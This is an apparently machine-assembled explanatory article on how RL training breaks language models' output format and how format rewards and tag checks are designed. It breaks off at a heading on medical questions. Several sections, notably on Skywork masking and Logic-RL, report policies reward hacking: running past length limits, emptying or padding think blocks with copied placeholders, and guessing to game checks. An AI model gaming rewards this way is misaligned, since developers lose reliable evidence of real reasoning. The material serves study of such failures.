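# Format breakdown and format rewards in reinforcement learning of language models

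## How a model's output gets its structure, and how training can change it

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own output. The model generates responses to a prompt, a grader gives each response a numerical score (the reward), and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually apply RL after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. RL has made models much better at mathematics, programming and using software tools, but it can also damage the format of their output. The model may omit the tags that separate reasoning from answer, continue a response until it reaches a length limit, produce JSON (a text format for data that programs exchange) that doesn't parse, or answer a plain question with headers and bullet points.

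Format breakdown is the loss or distortion of the output structure that a parser, grader or reader needs. It can happen because a language model generates both structure and content as tokens. Tokens include the words and word fragments that carry the content, but also tags, turn boundaries and the end of a response, so an update that shifts token probabilities can shift the structure too. In RL, the model being trained is called the policy, and a rollout is one response (or one multi-turn trajectory) that it generates during training.

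### From messages to tokens

Hugging Face's article *Agentic RL* (2026) shows how the question "What's 2+2?" becomes input to a small chat model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The conversation starts as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some text. A chat template is a rule that turns this list into one token sequence. It writes the messages out in order and wraps each one in special tokens, which mark structure and don't represent ordinary text.

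The question and the answer "4." become a sequence of 40 integers. Seven of them encode the question, between a marker that opens the turn (number 151644 in the vocabulary) and one that closes it (151645). A block of 21 tokens before this turn holds a default system message that neither the user nor the model wrote. (According to *Key Concepts*, in the documentation of Alibaba's Qwen models, the family has had no such default since Qwen3.) The policy generates three tokens: 19 for the digit, 13 for the full stop and 151645 to close the turn.

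Many errors can occur before the policy generates any text. Models can use different chat markers even when they descend from the same base model, as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B do, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. A program that applies the template in one step and tokenizes in another may add some special tokens twice. If it omits the tokens that open the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The program can keep running despite these mistakes. In *Lecture 4* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes silent implementation errors as the hardest bugs in RL code, harder than errors in the mathematics.

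The starting model also matters. A developer who runs RL directly on one of Qwen's base models, which have only been pre-trained, starts with a policy that has not yet learned the chat template or what its turn markers are for.

### The response and its end

The policy generates its response one token at a time. A reasoning model such as Qwen3 first writes its working between an opening and a closing think tag, then gives the answer. Generation stops when the policy produces the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, a special token that ends the response, or when the response reaches a length limit.

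Which token counts as EOS depends partly on configuration. Qwen uses one token to end a turn and another to end a document, and has no separate EOS token in training. Most inference software only has a setting for EOS, so Qwen's developers set it to the end-of-turn token. If it were set to the end-of-document token instead, a policy could answer "4.", end its turn correctly and keep generating.

Truncation means cutting a response off at the length limit before the model has produced an EOS token. This is unlikely for 2+2, but reasoning on hard problems gets long. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a limit of 32,768 tokens per response for much of one training run and 65,536 after that. A truncated response may end partway through its reasoning, with the think tag still open and no final answer to grade.

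### The answer extractor

Whether the correct response "4." receives a reward depends on the answer extractor, the code that finds the final answer in a response before grading. Many extractors look for the answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`. The extractor in a tutorial by WalkingLabs, which is about the simplest possible, searches the response for a box and returns the contents. If there is no box, the reward is 0, so "4." gets the same reward as the wrong answer "5." The search pattern also stops at the first closing brace, so a correct `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` reaches the grader as `\frac{1`.

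Better extractors exist, but the problem also occurs outside tutorials. Hugging Face's public leaderboard for open models once required solutions to hard mathematics problems to end with a fixed sentence announcing the final answer, and it marked many correct solutions wrong because they ended differently. Its comparison step also had faults, such as treating 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the maintainers replaced the grader and rescored all 3,751 models. Models gained an average of 61 correct answers out of 1,324 problems. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled because the old grader could not extract their boxed answers.

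*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison by applying three graders to the same 4,000 responses from Qwen3-8B. The prompt asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:", but the model had learned in earlier training to box its answers. Measured accuracy was 18.55% when the grader read only the "Answer:" line and compared strings. It rose to 78.15% when the grader could fall back on boxed answers, and to 96.35% when it also compared answers by symbolic algebra.

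The experimenters then trained the model to reason more briefly. Its score rose 66 points to 84.97% under the strictest grader and fell three points to 93.00% under the most lenient. The shorter responses used plainer notation, and some now followed the prompt by putting the answer on the "Answer:" line without a box. The training was a form of distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs (here, those of the same model when instructed to be concise), so this is not evidence about RL in particular. It does show that training aimed only at brevity can change where the model puts its answer and how it writes it.

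### Where the reward comes from

For many requests, no program can decide whether a response is good. Lambert's *Lecture 5* gives the example of explaining opportunity cost. For such requests, developers train a network, called a reward model, to score responses. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have people or another model choose the better one, and train the reward model to give the preferred response the higher score. RL then trains the policy to score higher on the reward model. DeepSeek-AI built one such reward model from 66,000 pairs, with another of its models as the judge, and kept preferred and rejected responses comparable in length so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour longer responses. Other features, such as markdown headers and bold text, can still raise the score if they are more common in preferred responses. DeepSeek-AI also used the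 preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final RL stage, because it had found that longer exposure may lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without giving better responses.

In mathematics and code, a program can check the answer. For mathematics, the accuracy reward is 1 if the extracted answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise; for code, the check runs the submitted program against a set of tests. Neither check uses a learned reward model, which could acquire a bias toward formatting such as bold text. DeepSeek-AI chose programmed checks for its reasoning tasks for a similar reason, because it judged learned reward models too easy to exploit in large-scale training. However, a programmed check evaluates very little of the response. If a response ends in `\boxed{4}`, the check compares only the "4" with the reference answer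 and ignores the rest.

### From rewards to updates

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in most of the experiments on reasoning, scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. The quantity that drives the update is the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy answers "What's 2+2?" four times, and an extractor that accepts only boxed answers grades the responses. One response boxes 4, one gives "4." without a box, one boxes 5, and one hits the length limit.

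- Rewards: 1, 0, 0, 0
- Group mean 0.25, group standard deviation 0.433
- Advantages: +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58

(The standard deviation here divides by the group size, as in Lambert's formula. Code that divides by one less would give +1.5 and −0.5.)

GRPO applies a response's advantage to all of its tokens, raising their probabilities if the advantage is positive and lowering them if it is negative. The unboxed "4." therefore gets the same downward push as the boxed 5, and over many such groups the policy should learn to box its answers, although the reward contains no term for boxes. The extractor in an accuracy reward imposes a format requirement, whether or not the developer intended one.

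If none of the four responses has a box, all four rewards are 0. Each reward then equals the group mean, so the group provides no training signal. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) A policy that never boxes an answer therefore can't learn to do so from this reward.

Many RL objectives include a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the policy before RL. The penalty discourages drift in any direction, including changes in format that the reward does not measure.

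The penalty guards against repeated text, switches of language and too many special characters, among other problems, according to the regularization chapter of Manning's textbook on the subject. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that reasoning recipes frequently dropped it, and that recent recipes for tool-using agents, including GLM-5 and the Kimi series, have none. In his own project on computer terminal agents, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set the penalty to zero.

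### Three causes of breakdown

Sometimes the reward reinforces the wrong structure. A reward model that has come to favour headers will produce a policy that writes headers, and an extractor that can read `0.5` but not a boxed fraction will favour decimals. More training should then make the output worse, because the policy is already learning the structure that earns a higher reward.

Structure can also break down because the reward ignores it. Two responses that differ only in layout get the same score, so the layout can change as training updates the model. DeepSeek-AI trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with programmed checks and no preceding fine-tuning. The model became strong at mathematics, but its reasoning grew hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Its reward did not depend on the language of the reasoning. For the successor model, the developers added a reward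 for the share of words in the target language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

Sometimes the policy's output is also sound, but the software changes it between sampling and grading. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* documents a case in Qwen3's chat template. When the conversation ends with the assistant calling a multiplication tool, the template puts an empty pair of think tags before the call. Once the tool's result is added, the template writes the same assistant turn without the tags. The tokens can change even when the text stays the same. If a policy produces "hello" as two tokens, decoding them to text and encoding that text again may give a single token. If training uses the changed version, it updates the policy on a sequence the policy never generated.

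These causes can occur together, and they may look alike because any of them could make think tags appear rare on a dashboard. To tell them apart, a developer can first compare the sampled tokens with the text that reached the grader. If the tags are in the tokens but missing from the text, changing the reward won't restore them. Otherwise, the developer can take a well-formed response, break its structure by hand, and score both versions. If the broken version scores higher, the reward favors the wrong structure, and if the scores are equal, the reward ignores structure.

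### The format reward

When the reward ignores a structure that somebody needs, the obvious remedy is to add a format reward, which rewards the structure of a response whatever its content. Lambert describes the purpose of format rewards as "usability, not correctness". Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* documents a function from TRL, the company's library for this kind of training, that returns 1.0 if a pair of think tags encloses the reasoning and 0.0 if not. The documentation gives two sample responses that are identical except that one lacks a closing tag. That one gets 0.0 and the other gets 1.0. A response whose reasoning concluded that 2+2 is 5 would also get 1.0 if its tags were correct.

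In its general additive form the total is

reward = accuracy reward + *w* × format reward

where the weight *w* sets how much the structure is worth next to a right answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward used equal weights. With *w* = 1, a correct answer in the right format earns 2 and a wrong answer in the right format earns 1. So does a correct answer in the wrong format, provided that the extractor can still find it.

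The alternative is a gated reward, in which one component is given only if another condition is met. If the accuracy reward requires the right format, and format earns nothing by itself, a correct answer in the right format gets 1 and every other response gets 0.

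## Responses that do not end: missing end-of-sequence tokens

A response without an EOS token continues until it reaches the length limit. The extra text takes computing time, and it can make the answer hard to find or leave too little room for it. EOS is only one of the hundreds or thousands of tokens in a response, and a reward based only on the final answer may be the same whether or not the model produces EOS.

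Developers dealt with missing EOS tokens in summarization well before reasoning models. They used a fixed penalty, which is harder to apply when a response has good reason to be long.

### The fixed penalty in summarization

In 2020, OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is RL against a reward model trained on people's preferences. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced that work with open models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and listed more than 20 implementation details, several of which concern the end-of-sequence (EOS) token.

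One cause of missing EOS tokens arises before RL. Training code pads short sequences so that all sequences in a batch have the same length, and it excludes the padding tokens from the loss. Developers commonly use the EOS token as padding, so the code also excludes the real EOS token at the end of each example summary, and the model never learns to end a summary. Huang and colleagues warn that such a model often keeps writing summary text. They used a separate padding token, and their final models learned to end their summaries.

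The reward model also depends on the EOS token. It outputs a value at every token of the summary, but its training loss uses only the value at EOS. In one summary that ended "leave me alone?", the values were −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at EOS, so the score was 0.65. The values at tokens other than EOS were almost always negative for every policy and reward model the researchers examined. A summary that reaches the length limit without an EOS token has no defined score, because the code can still read the value at its last token, but nothing in training tied that value to quality.

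The procedure that Huang and colleagues call the "EOS trick" supplies one:

1. Sample 53 tokens for every summary, continuing even after an EOS token.
2. Cut the summary at its first EOS token and replace the rest with padding.
3. Score the result with the reward model, or give it −1 if it contains no EOS token.

They only suspect that OpenAI's 2020 code did this, because summaries from OpenAI's released model always ended with EOS and always stayed under 48 tokens, the limit in OpenAI's tokenizer. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) finds the −1 already in OpenAI's 2019 code, which trained models to continue a text for 24 tokens. That code looked for a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, cut the continuation there, and gave −1 if there was none. The full stop was a rough marker for the end of a sentence, meant to make the continuations easier for people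 to judge.

The penalty also shortens responses, so it enforces a length limit as well as a format requirement. A summary that would have ended well at token 60 gets the same −1 as one that would never have ended, so the policy learns to finish early. This was welcome in this task because the human-written reference summaries also fit within the limit, and comparing summaries of similar length is fairer.

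How severe a score of −1 is depends on the other scores. Huang and colleagues shifted the reward model's output so that the reference summaries average 0, which makes −1 mildly bad, but finished summaries can score much lower. For one post, the reference summary scored −1.66 and a finished summary by the model before RL scored −3.42. The base model rambled until the length limit cut it off, and its text scored −6.72, which the EOS trick would have raised to −1. On such a post, the policy would gain by not ending its summary. This is an inference from a single example, and the trained policies did end their summaries, so the incentive was evidently too weak to matter there. A penalty below the lowest score of any finished summary would remove the incentive.

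This kind of penalty cannot help a policy that never generates EOS, because all its responses get the same −1, just as all responses from a policy that never boxes its answers get 0. The padding error can therefore leave a model in a state that RL cannot fix.

### Truncated reasoning

Reasoning models usually need no special penalty for unfinished responses, because a response truncated before its final answer already scores as low as a wrong one. Developers have disagreed about whether truncated responses should score that low.

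GRPO changes the probability of stopping in two ways. When a correct response ends with an EOS token, its positive advantage makes EOS more likely at that point. A truncated response has no EOS token, but its negative advantage lowers the probability of the tokens it does contain, which leaves more probability for the alternatives, including EOS.

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) regarded the penalty on truncated responses as noise. A response can reason soundly and still reach the length limit, and penalizing it may teach the policy that the reasoning was bad. They trained a base model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The model scored 30% with plain GRPO and 36% when they also masked the loss of truncated responses, so that these responses had no effect on the update.

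Masking removes the unfair penalty, but it also removes a reason to finish in time. Yu and colleagues therefore added a penalty that starts before the limit and grows gradually. For a response of length *L* it is

- 0, if *L* ≤ *L*max − *L*cache
- ((*L*max − *L*cache) − *L*) / *L*cache, if *L*max − *L*cache < *L* ≤ *L*max
- −1, if *L* > *L*max

where *L*max is the length limit (20,480 tokens) and *L*cache is the stretch before it in which the penalty grows (4,096 tokens). Responses of up to 16,384 tokens pay nothing. A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the stretch and pays (16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096 = −0.5.

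The correctness reward in this work is +1 or −1, so a correct response of 18,432 tokens gets 0.5 in total. A correct response that ends exactly at the limit gets 0, and a short wrong answer gets −1. The penalty therefore favors shorter correct answers but never gives a short wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one.

The score rose from 38% to 41% after the soft penalty was added, and the full recipe reached 50%. The techniques were added one after another, with an unrelated change between the masking and the soft penalty, so the gains don't show what either one would achieve alone.

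He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, also tested masking and decided against it. Their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. To save computation, they began RL with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which at first cut off about 40% of responses.

They point out that the average accuracy reward for a prompt is a product:

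average reward = share of responses that finish × accuracy of those that finish

Average reward is the share of responses that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those responses, and training can raise either factor. Suppose 60% of responses finish and 70% of those are correct, for an average reward of 0.42. If 95% finish and only 60% of those are correct, the average rises to 0.57, even though the finished responses are less accurate. Similarly, in the first 100 steps of the actual run, overall accuracy rose because far fewer responses hit the limit, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply and only later slowly improved. A developer who logs only one of these numbers can easily misread such a run.

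To make training concentrate on the second factor, He and colleagues compared no masking with two ways of masking truncated responses. Both ways set the advantage of truncated responses to zero, but they differ in whether those responses still count in the group mean and standard deviation. The table shows an invented example with one correct, one wrong and two truncated responses.

| Response | No mask | Masked, still counted in the mean | Masked, left out of the mean |
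|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Truncated | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |

Without a mask, the two finished responses have a combined advantage of +1.15 and the truncated ones −1.15, so the update favours finishing. With a mask, the finished responses keep their +1.15 as long as the truncated ones still count in the mean. If the mean excludes the truncated responses, the advantages of the finished ones sum to zero, and the update no longer favours finishing.

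The experimental results match this arithmetic. When truncated responses were left out of the mean, accuracy among finished responses rose, but more and more responses hit the limit and overall training accuracy fell. He and colleagues say this is apparently "a form of reward hacking". They do not explain the mechanism, but a likely one is that the table assigns −1.00 to a wrong answer and 0 to a truncated one. Accuracy among finished responses then rises if the policy runs past the limit on problems it would otherwise get wrong. The results for the variant that kept truncated responses in the mean fell between those of the other two.

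Masking truncated responses brought no benefit in the end. When the researchers gave the trained models 32,000 tokens, enough to avoid most truncation, all three versions had the same accuracy on AIME 2024. The unmasked version, which penalized truncated responses, used tokens more efficiently. In the run for the released mathematics model, training without a mask at the 8,000-token limit cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at comparable accuracy. The early pressure to be brief did no lasting harm, since responses grew longer and more accurate again once the researchers raised the limit.

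The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to, and the different starting models may explain the difference. A distilled model that averages 12,500 tokens and does as well with 5,400 has plenty of room to shorten its responses, and a penalty on truncated responses teaches it to do so. A base model still has to learn to reason at length, and the same penalty may discourage the long attempts from which it would learn. This explanation is an inference, and testing it would require training both starting models under the same length limit. The size of the penalty probably isn't the reason. One team gave failures −1 and the other 0, but after GRPO's normalization, rewards of +1 and −1 yield the same advantages as 1 and 0.

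### Garbled text after the answer

In the cases above, the accuracy reward penalized a missing EOS token because truncation removed the answer. If the policy gives its answer first and then fails to stop, truncation leaves the answer in place. An extractor can still read it, and the response may get full reward however much text follows.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026, *Ring-Zero*) encountered this problem while training a trillion-parameter model by RL directly from a pre-trained base model. Because of cost, they compared formats on a smaller version with 104 billion parameters. Format A required a pair of think tags around the reasoning, followed by the answer. Format B also required a pair of answer tags, and an EOS token after the closing answer tag.

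Under Format A, responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The researchers read the raw text and found that the model was adding endless garbled text after its answer. Under Format B, responses ended properly and this growth stopped. The researchers adopted Format B for every stage of training, including the training of the trillion-parameter model.

Format A did not directly reward garbled text, but all tokens of a response share its advantage, so a correct response that ends in garbled text reinforces that text along with the solution. The loss that Tang and colleagues used in their first stage makes this worse because it sums over tokens without dividing by the length of the response. If a solution takes 1,000 tokens and 9,000 tokens of garbled text follow, nine tenths of the reinforced tokens are garbled, and the response contributes ten times as many terms to the update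 as one that stopped after the solution.

Requiring EOS changes the sign of the advantage for a correct response that doesn't end. The next table gives invented advantages for a group with one correct response that ends, one correct response that doesn't, and two wrong responses that end. It includes two versions of Format B because the paper describes the reward in two ways. The general description adds an accuracy reward and a format reward, each 0 or 1. In the comparison of formats, only properly terminated responses receive "any credit", so a correct response that doesn't end would lose its accuracy reward too.

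| Response | Format A | Format B, rewards added | Format B, accuracy gated by termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ends | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Correct, garbled tail | +1.00 | −0.58 | −1.41 |
| Wrong, ends | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Wrong, ends | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0 |

Under Format A, the garbled response gets the same positive advantage as the clean one. Under either version of Format B it gets a negative advantage, so the explanation holds for both, although the gated version discourages the garbled response more strongly. Format B added the answer tags and the EOS requirement together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The EOS requirement is the natural explanation for why the tails disappeared, since without it a policy could write garbled text after a closing answer tag as easily as after a bare answer.

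A policy that reliably ends its responses can still make them far too long. Tang and colleagues tracked easy questions that the model already answered correctly on the first attempt, and found that its responses to them kept getting longer during training. Doubling the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but barely raised the reward. To control this growth, they selected the shortest correct response to each question after the first stage, removed redundant passages, and trained the base model on the results. They then resumed RL with a loss that divides by response length. This loss had kept lengths flat in a separate test.

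That last finding seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who blamed division by response length for unhealthy growth in length and switched to a loss that weights all tokens equally. They argued that long responses were often gibberish or repetition, and that dividing by length diluted the penalty on each bad token. Both findings make sense if equal weighting strengthens the effect of long responses on training, whether they are rewarded or penalized. It would then deter long responses when most of them are wrong, and add to the growth when most are correct or when garbled text follows a correct answer. This explanation is also an inference, but it suggests checking whether the longest responses in a batch have positive or negative advantages before choosing the loss.

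### A limit of 70 characters

Format B helped, but Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, describe a rule against trailing text that did harm. They train small models (1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters) on mathematics with a mixture of 13 or 35 prompt templates, and most of the templates that ask for a particular format have their own format reward. They recommend simple rewards that add a fraction of a point for each required element. They still found format rewards useful in general. When they used only the accuracy reward, the model largely ignored the templates' instructions, and accuracy collapsed after about 1,500 steps. With format rewards, the same model kept improving beyond 2,000 steps.

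One format reward was meant to stop the model from writing gibberish after its answer. It returns 1 if at most 70 characters follow the last `\boxed{}` in the response, and 0 otherwise. Lu and colleagues report that this rule can cause early collapse and substantially worse performance, and they use it as their example of an overly restrictive reward. They give no numbers or training curve to show the size of the effect. The standard methods they compared against also collapsed, after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, so the rule may have hastened an instability that was already there.

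Both rules target text after the answer, and neither paper explains why one helped and the other hurt. The explanation below is an inference from the code and the training set-ups.

The 70-character rule counts the characters after the last box and does not check for EOS, so a policy can satisfy it without ending its response. A response that repeats `\boxed{4}` until it hits the length limit would normally pass, since each new box resets the count. Gibberish followed by a box would also pass. Format B fails any response that hits the length limit.

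The 70-character rule also penalizes good responses. Suppose the policy boxes its answer to "What's 2+2?" and adds, "This agrees with a direct count, since two apples and two more apples make four." That sentence has 80 characters, so the format reward is 0, the same as for a page of gibberish. In a group where every response is correct, the format reward alone determines the advantages, so the update would discourage a short check of the answer. Format B lets the policy explain the answer inside the answer tags, as long as it stops after closing them. If the 70-character rule often penalized good responses this way, it added the kind of noise that Yu and colleagues wanted to remove by masking.

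The difference may also have little to do with the rules. Tang and colleagues trained a model about 60 times larger and kept a small KL penalty in the first stage. When they removed the penalty in a separate test, the reward eventually crashed. Lu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. They found that adding a strong one to plain GRPO delayed collapse, though accuracy stayed well below that of their own method. A small model trained without a KL penalty might have collapsed under Format B too. Training the same model under both rules, with and without the penalty, would show how much of the damage came from the 70-character limit.

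## Reasoning tags: what a tag check accepts

Format B, which stopped the garbled text in Tang and colleagues' runs, also required two pairs of tags, one around the reasoning and one around the answer. Rewards for such tags became common after DeepSeek-AI used one to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They take little compute because the code only searches for a few fixed strings. Most of these checks don't test the text between the tags, so a policy can pass them with an empty think block or its reasoning in the wrong place.

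### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's prompt and reward

DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as a base model without fine-tuning on conversations, so its prompt had to explain the set-up in ordinary text. The short template in *DeepSeek-R1* describes a user who asks a question and an assistant who thinks before answering, with the reasoning inside think tags and the answer inside answer tags. It shows this layout once, using the placeholders "reasoning process here" and "answer here", then gives the question and ends where the assistant's response should begin.

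DeepSeek-AI describes the format reward as an incentive to put the reasoning inside think tags, and gave it the same weight as the accuracy reward. It is unclear from this description whether the code also checked the answer tags, the order of the tags or the text around them.

DeepSeek-AI wanted the reasoning kept separate to make the model easier to interpret and its reasoning easier to analyse afterwards. The separation also helped in training the successor, DeepSeek-R1. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, so a program had to be able to tell where the reasoning ended. The safety reward model scored the whole response.

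When training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the developers constrained only the structure of its responses, to see how its reasoning would develop without constraints on content. A tag check like this would normally accept an empty think block, but the model's responses grew longer during training, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The accuracy reward probably kept the model reasoning in the think block, since competition problems are hard to solve without intermediate steps. This incentive is weaker on easier problems, and some policies stop reasoning when they can earn the reward without it.

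### Three checks and four responses

DeepSeek-AI released the model's weights but not its training code, so other developers wrote their own checks. Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of the work, supplied two that Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATQuest*, adapted to train a 7-billion-parameter model on logic problems. The first counts tags. Slightly condensed, it reads:

```
score = 0
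for tag in ["‹think›", "‹/think›", "‹answer›", "‹/answer›"]:
    if response.count(tag) == 1:
        score += 0.25
```

Each tag that occurs exactly once earns 0.25, wherever it stands. The second check searches the response for a pattern and pays the share of the text that the pattern covers:

```
pattern = r"‹think›.*?‹/think›\s?‹answer›.*?‹/answer›"
match = re.search(pattern, response, re.DOTALL)
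score = len(match.group()) / len(response) if match else 0
```

Here `.*?` stands for any text, including none, and `\s?` allows at most one space or line break between the two blocks. A third kind of check requires the pattern to cover the whole response. Fireworks AI's *Reward Functions Overview* gives a pattern of this kind, in which `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the text and `\n` is a line break:

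```
pattern = r"^‹think›\n.*?‹/think›\n‹answer›\n.*?‹/answer›$"
score = 1 if re.search(pattern, response, re.DOTALL) else 0
```

The table applies all three to each of four responses to "What's 2+2?". It runs the tags and text together, but in the actual strings each tag and piece of text is on its own line.

| Response | Tag count | Pattern anywhere | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper: `‹think› Two and two make four. ‹/think› ‹answer› 4 ‹/answer›` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
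| Empty think block: `‹think› ‹/think› ‹answer› 4 ‹/answer›` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong order: `‹answer› 4 ‹/answer› ‹think› Two and two make four. ‹/think›` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning in the answer block: `‹think› Let me see. ‹/think› ‹answer› Two and two make four, so 4. ‹/answer›` | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two patterns catch the wrong order, which matters because a policy that answers first cannot use the reasoning that follows. None of the checks catches the empty block or the misplaced reasoning. A policy could copy the layout example from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's prompt, placeholders included, and get a full score on the first two checks. It would fail the third only because the example lacks the required line breaks.

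The checks differ more when a response has extra text. If 9,000 characters of gibberish follow a well-formed response of 1,000 characters, the tag count still gives 1, the search gives 0.1 and the whole-response check gives 0. If the policy instead writes two think-and-answer sequences in a row, every tag occurs twice, so the tag count gives 0. The search matches only the first sequence and gives about 0.5. The whole-response check gives 1 because its `.*?` can also match the tags in the middle. A developer who wants a single think block followed by a single answer therefore needs both the tag count and the whole-response check.

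The whole-response check also enforces unnecessary layout rules, giving 0 to a proper response written on a single line. Suppose a base model produces four responses, one with a pair of think tags but no answer tags, and three with no tags at all. The whole-response check gives all four 0, so GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. The tag count gives them 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the update favours the response with tags. Partial credit is therefore useful early in training, though it doesn't check the order of the tags.

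Zhao and colleagues used the count and the search together, giving each a weight of 0.05 and a correct solution a weight of 1.0. A correct response with properly formatted tags would score 1.10, and one with its tags in the wrong order would score 1.05. A correct response with an empty think block would also score 1.10.

The think-tag function in Hugging Face's TRL library is meant to accept an empty reasoning block. Its unit tests list five responses that must score 1.0, and one of them has nothing between its think tags and carries the comment "Empty reasoning". The nine that must score 0.0 have missing, nested or repeated tags, or text before the opening tag. Accepting an empty block can be reasonable, since Qwen3's own template writes one before some tool calls. The function ignores answer tags, and its pattern, as reproduced in Mintlify's copy of the documentation, allows any text or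 none after the closing think tag. It would therefore also accept a response that reasons and then gives no answer.

Two of the nine failing examples have reasoning, a closing tag and an answer, but no opening tag. A policy produces this output if the developer puts the opening tag at the end of the prompt, as some do to help a base model get started. The check then has to run on the prompt's tag plus the response, or it will fail every rollout.

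### A check with a parser behind it

Some developers can be strict about tags because a program reads the answer block. *Saliency-R1* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision model to describe the most eye-catching objects in a picture. A second model takes each description, such as "a green apple on the left", and marks that object's pixels. The descriptions need their own tags inside the answer block, and a malformed response breaks the pipeline.

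Their format reward gives a response 0.5 if it has exactly one well-formed think block and exactly one well-formed answer block, with no nesting, truncation or duplication. It gives another 0.5 if the answer block contains the right kind of description tags for the task, each properly closed. Format and correctness have equal weight in the total reward.

The second half shows how a check can catch the fourth response in the table. If the answer block may hold only tagged descriptions, or only a number, the check can reject any reasoning there. In mathematics, the answer extractor may already reject such responses. If it compares the whole answer block with "4", the sentence "Two and two make four, so 4." earns no accuracy reward, but an extractor that takes the last number in the block would accept it.

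The think block has no comparable protection, because no program needs to parse it. The rule, as Li and colleagues describe it, requires only that the block be well formed, so an empty block can pass.

### The shortcuts in Logic-RL

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, watched what their policy did with an imperfect tag check and revised the check as they went. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one example, Zoey remarks that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver states that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The model has to work out who is what. (Zoey is a knave and Oliver a knight.)

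Their system prompt closely follows DeepSeek-R1-Zero's template and adds that the answer block should state the identity of each character. Under the early rules, the researchers kept seeing the policy collect reward in ways they had not intended:

- It skipped the think block and answered directly.
- It put its reasoning inside the answer tags.
- It guessed repeatedly without proper reasoning.
- It added irrelevant nonsense to the answer.
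- It gave the correct answer in a layout that the extractor could not read.
- It went back to thinking after it had already given an answer.
- It filled the think block with the original question, or with phrases such as "thinking process here".

The last item is the placeholder copied from the prompt, or something very close to it. The layout example in the prompt shows the policy a text that passes the tag check but contains no reasoning.

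Xie and colleagues give four examples of the conditions they added. Each tag must appear exactly once, which rules out a missing think block and a return to thinking after the answer. The tags must be in the right order, which rules out answering first. The conclusion must be readable, and it must be in a form the extractor can handle. Code can test all four, at least when the set of permitted answers is as small as it is here.

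The remaining condition, the only one of the four that isn't about structure, is that the think block must contain genuine reasoning. This is what the researchers wanted from the tags, but their description of the reward mentions pattern matching and gives no test for genuine reasoning. A program could require a minimum length, ban certain phrases or compare the block with the question. Each rule would remove some of the shortcuts on the list, but a policy could still restate the puzzle in other words at sufficient length.

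A correct format scores +1 and an incorrect one −1. Once the format has passed, the code checks the answer and awards 2 for a complete match, −1.5 for a mismatch and −2 if the answer is missing or unreadable. A well-formatted response therefore totals 3, −0.5 or −1. A format failure totals −3 if it also counts as an unreadable answer, which is the natural reading.

With this scale, guessing in the correct format is a poor strategy. A puzzle with three characters has eight possible answers, so a blind guess earns an average of 3 × 1/8 − 0.5 × 7/8, or about −0.06. The starting model already solved 40% of such puzzles, which would earn an average of 0.9 if the format were correct. With seven characters, a blind guess has a 1 in 128 chance of being right. The puzzles therefore discourage empty reasoning, as long as the policy can't find the answer without written working.

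The trained model solved 89% of puzzles on average, up from 19%, and 80% of those with seven characters, up from 2%. Its responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000. Xie and colleagues call the final reward "nearly unhackable". A policy that mostly guessed or copied placeholders would be unlikely to produce these results, but the choice of puzzles may have contributed as much to them as the tag rules did.

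Strict rules also affected the choice of starting model. The researchers first considered Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it strongly tended to write Python code blocks. Removing the system prompt and penalizing certain markdown styles did not fully stop this, so they chose a different model. They also recommend ending the prompt with an opening think tag, because this makes the format much easier for a base model to follow.

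### Early answers in medical questions

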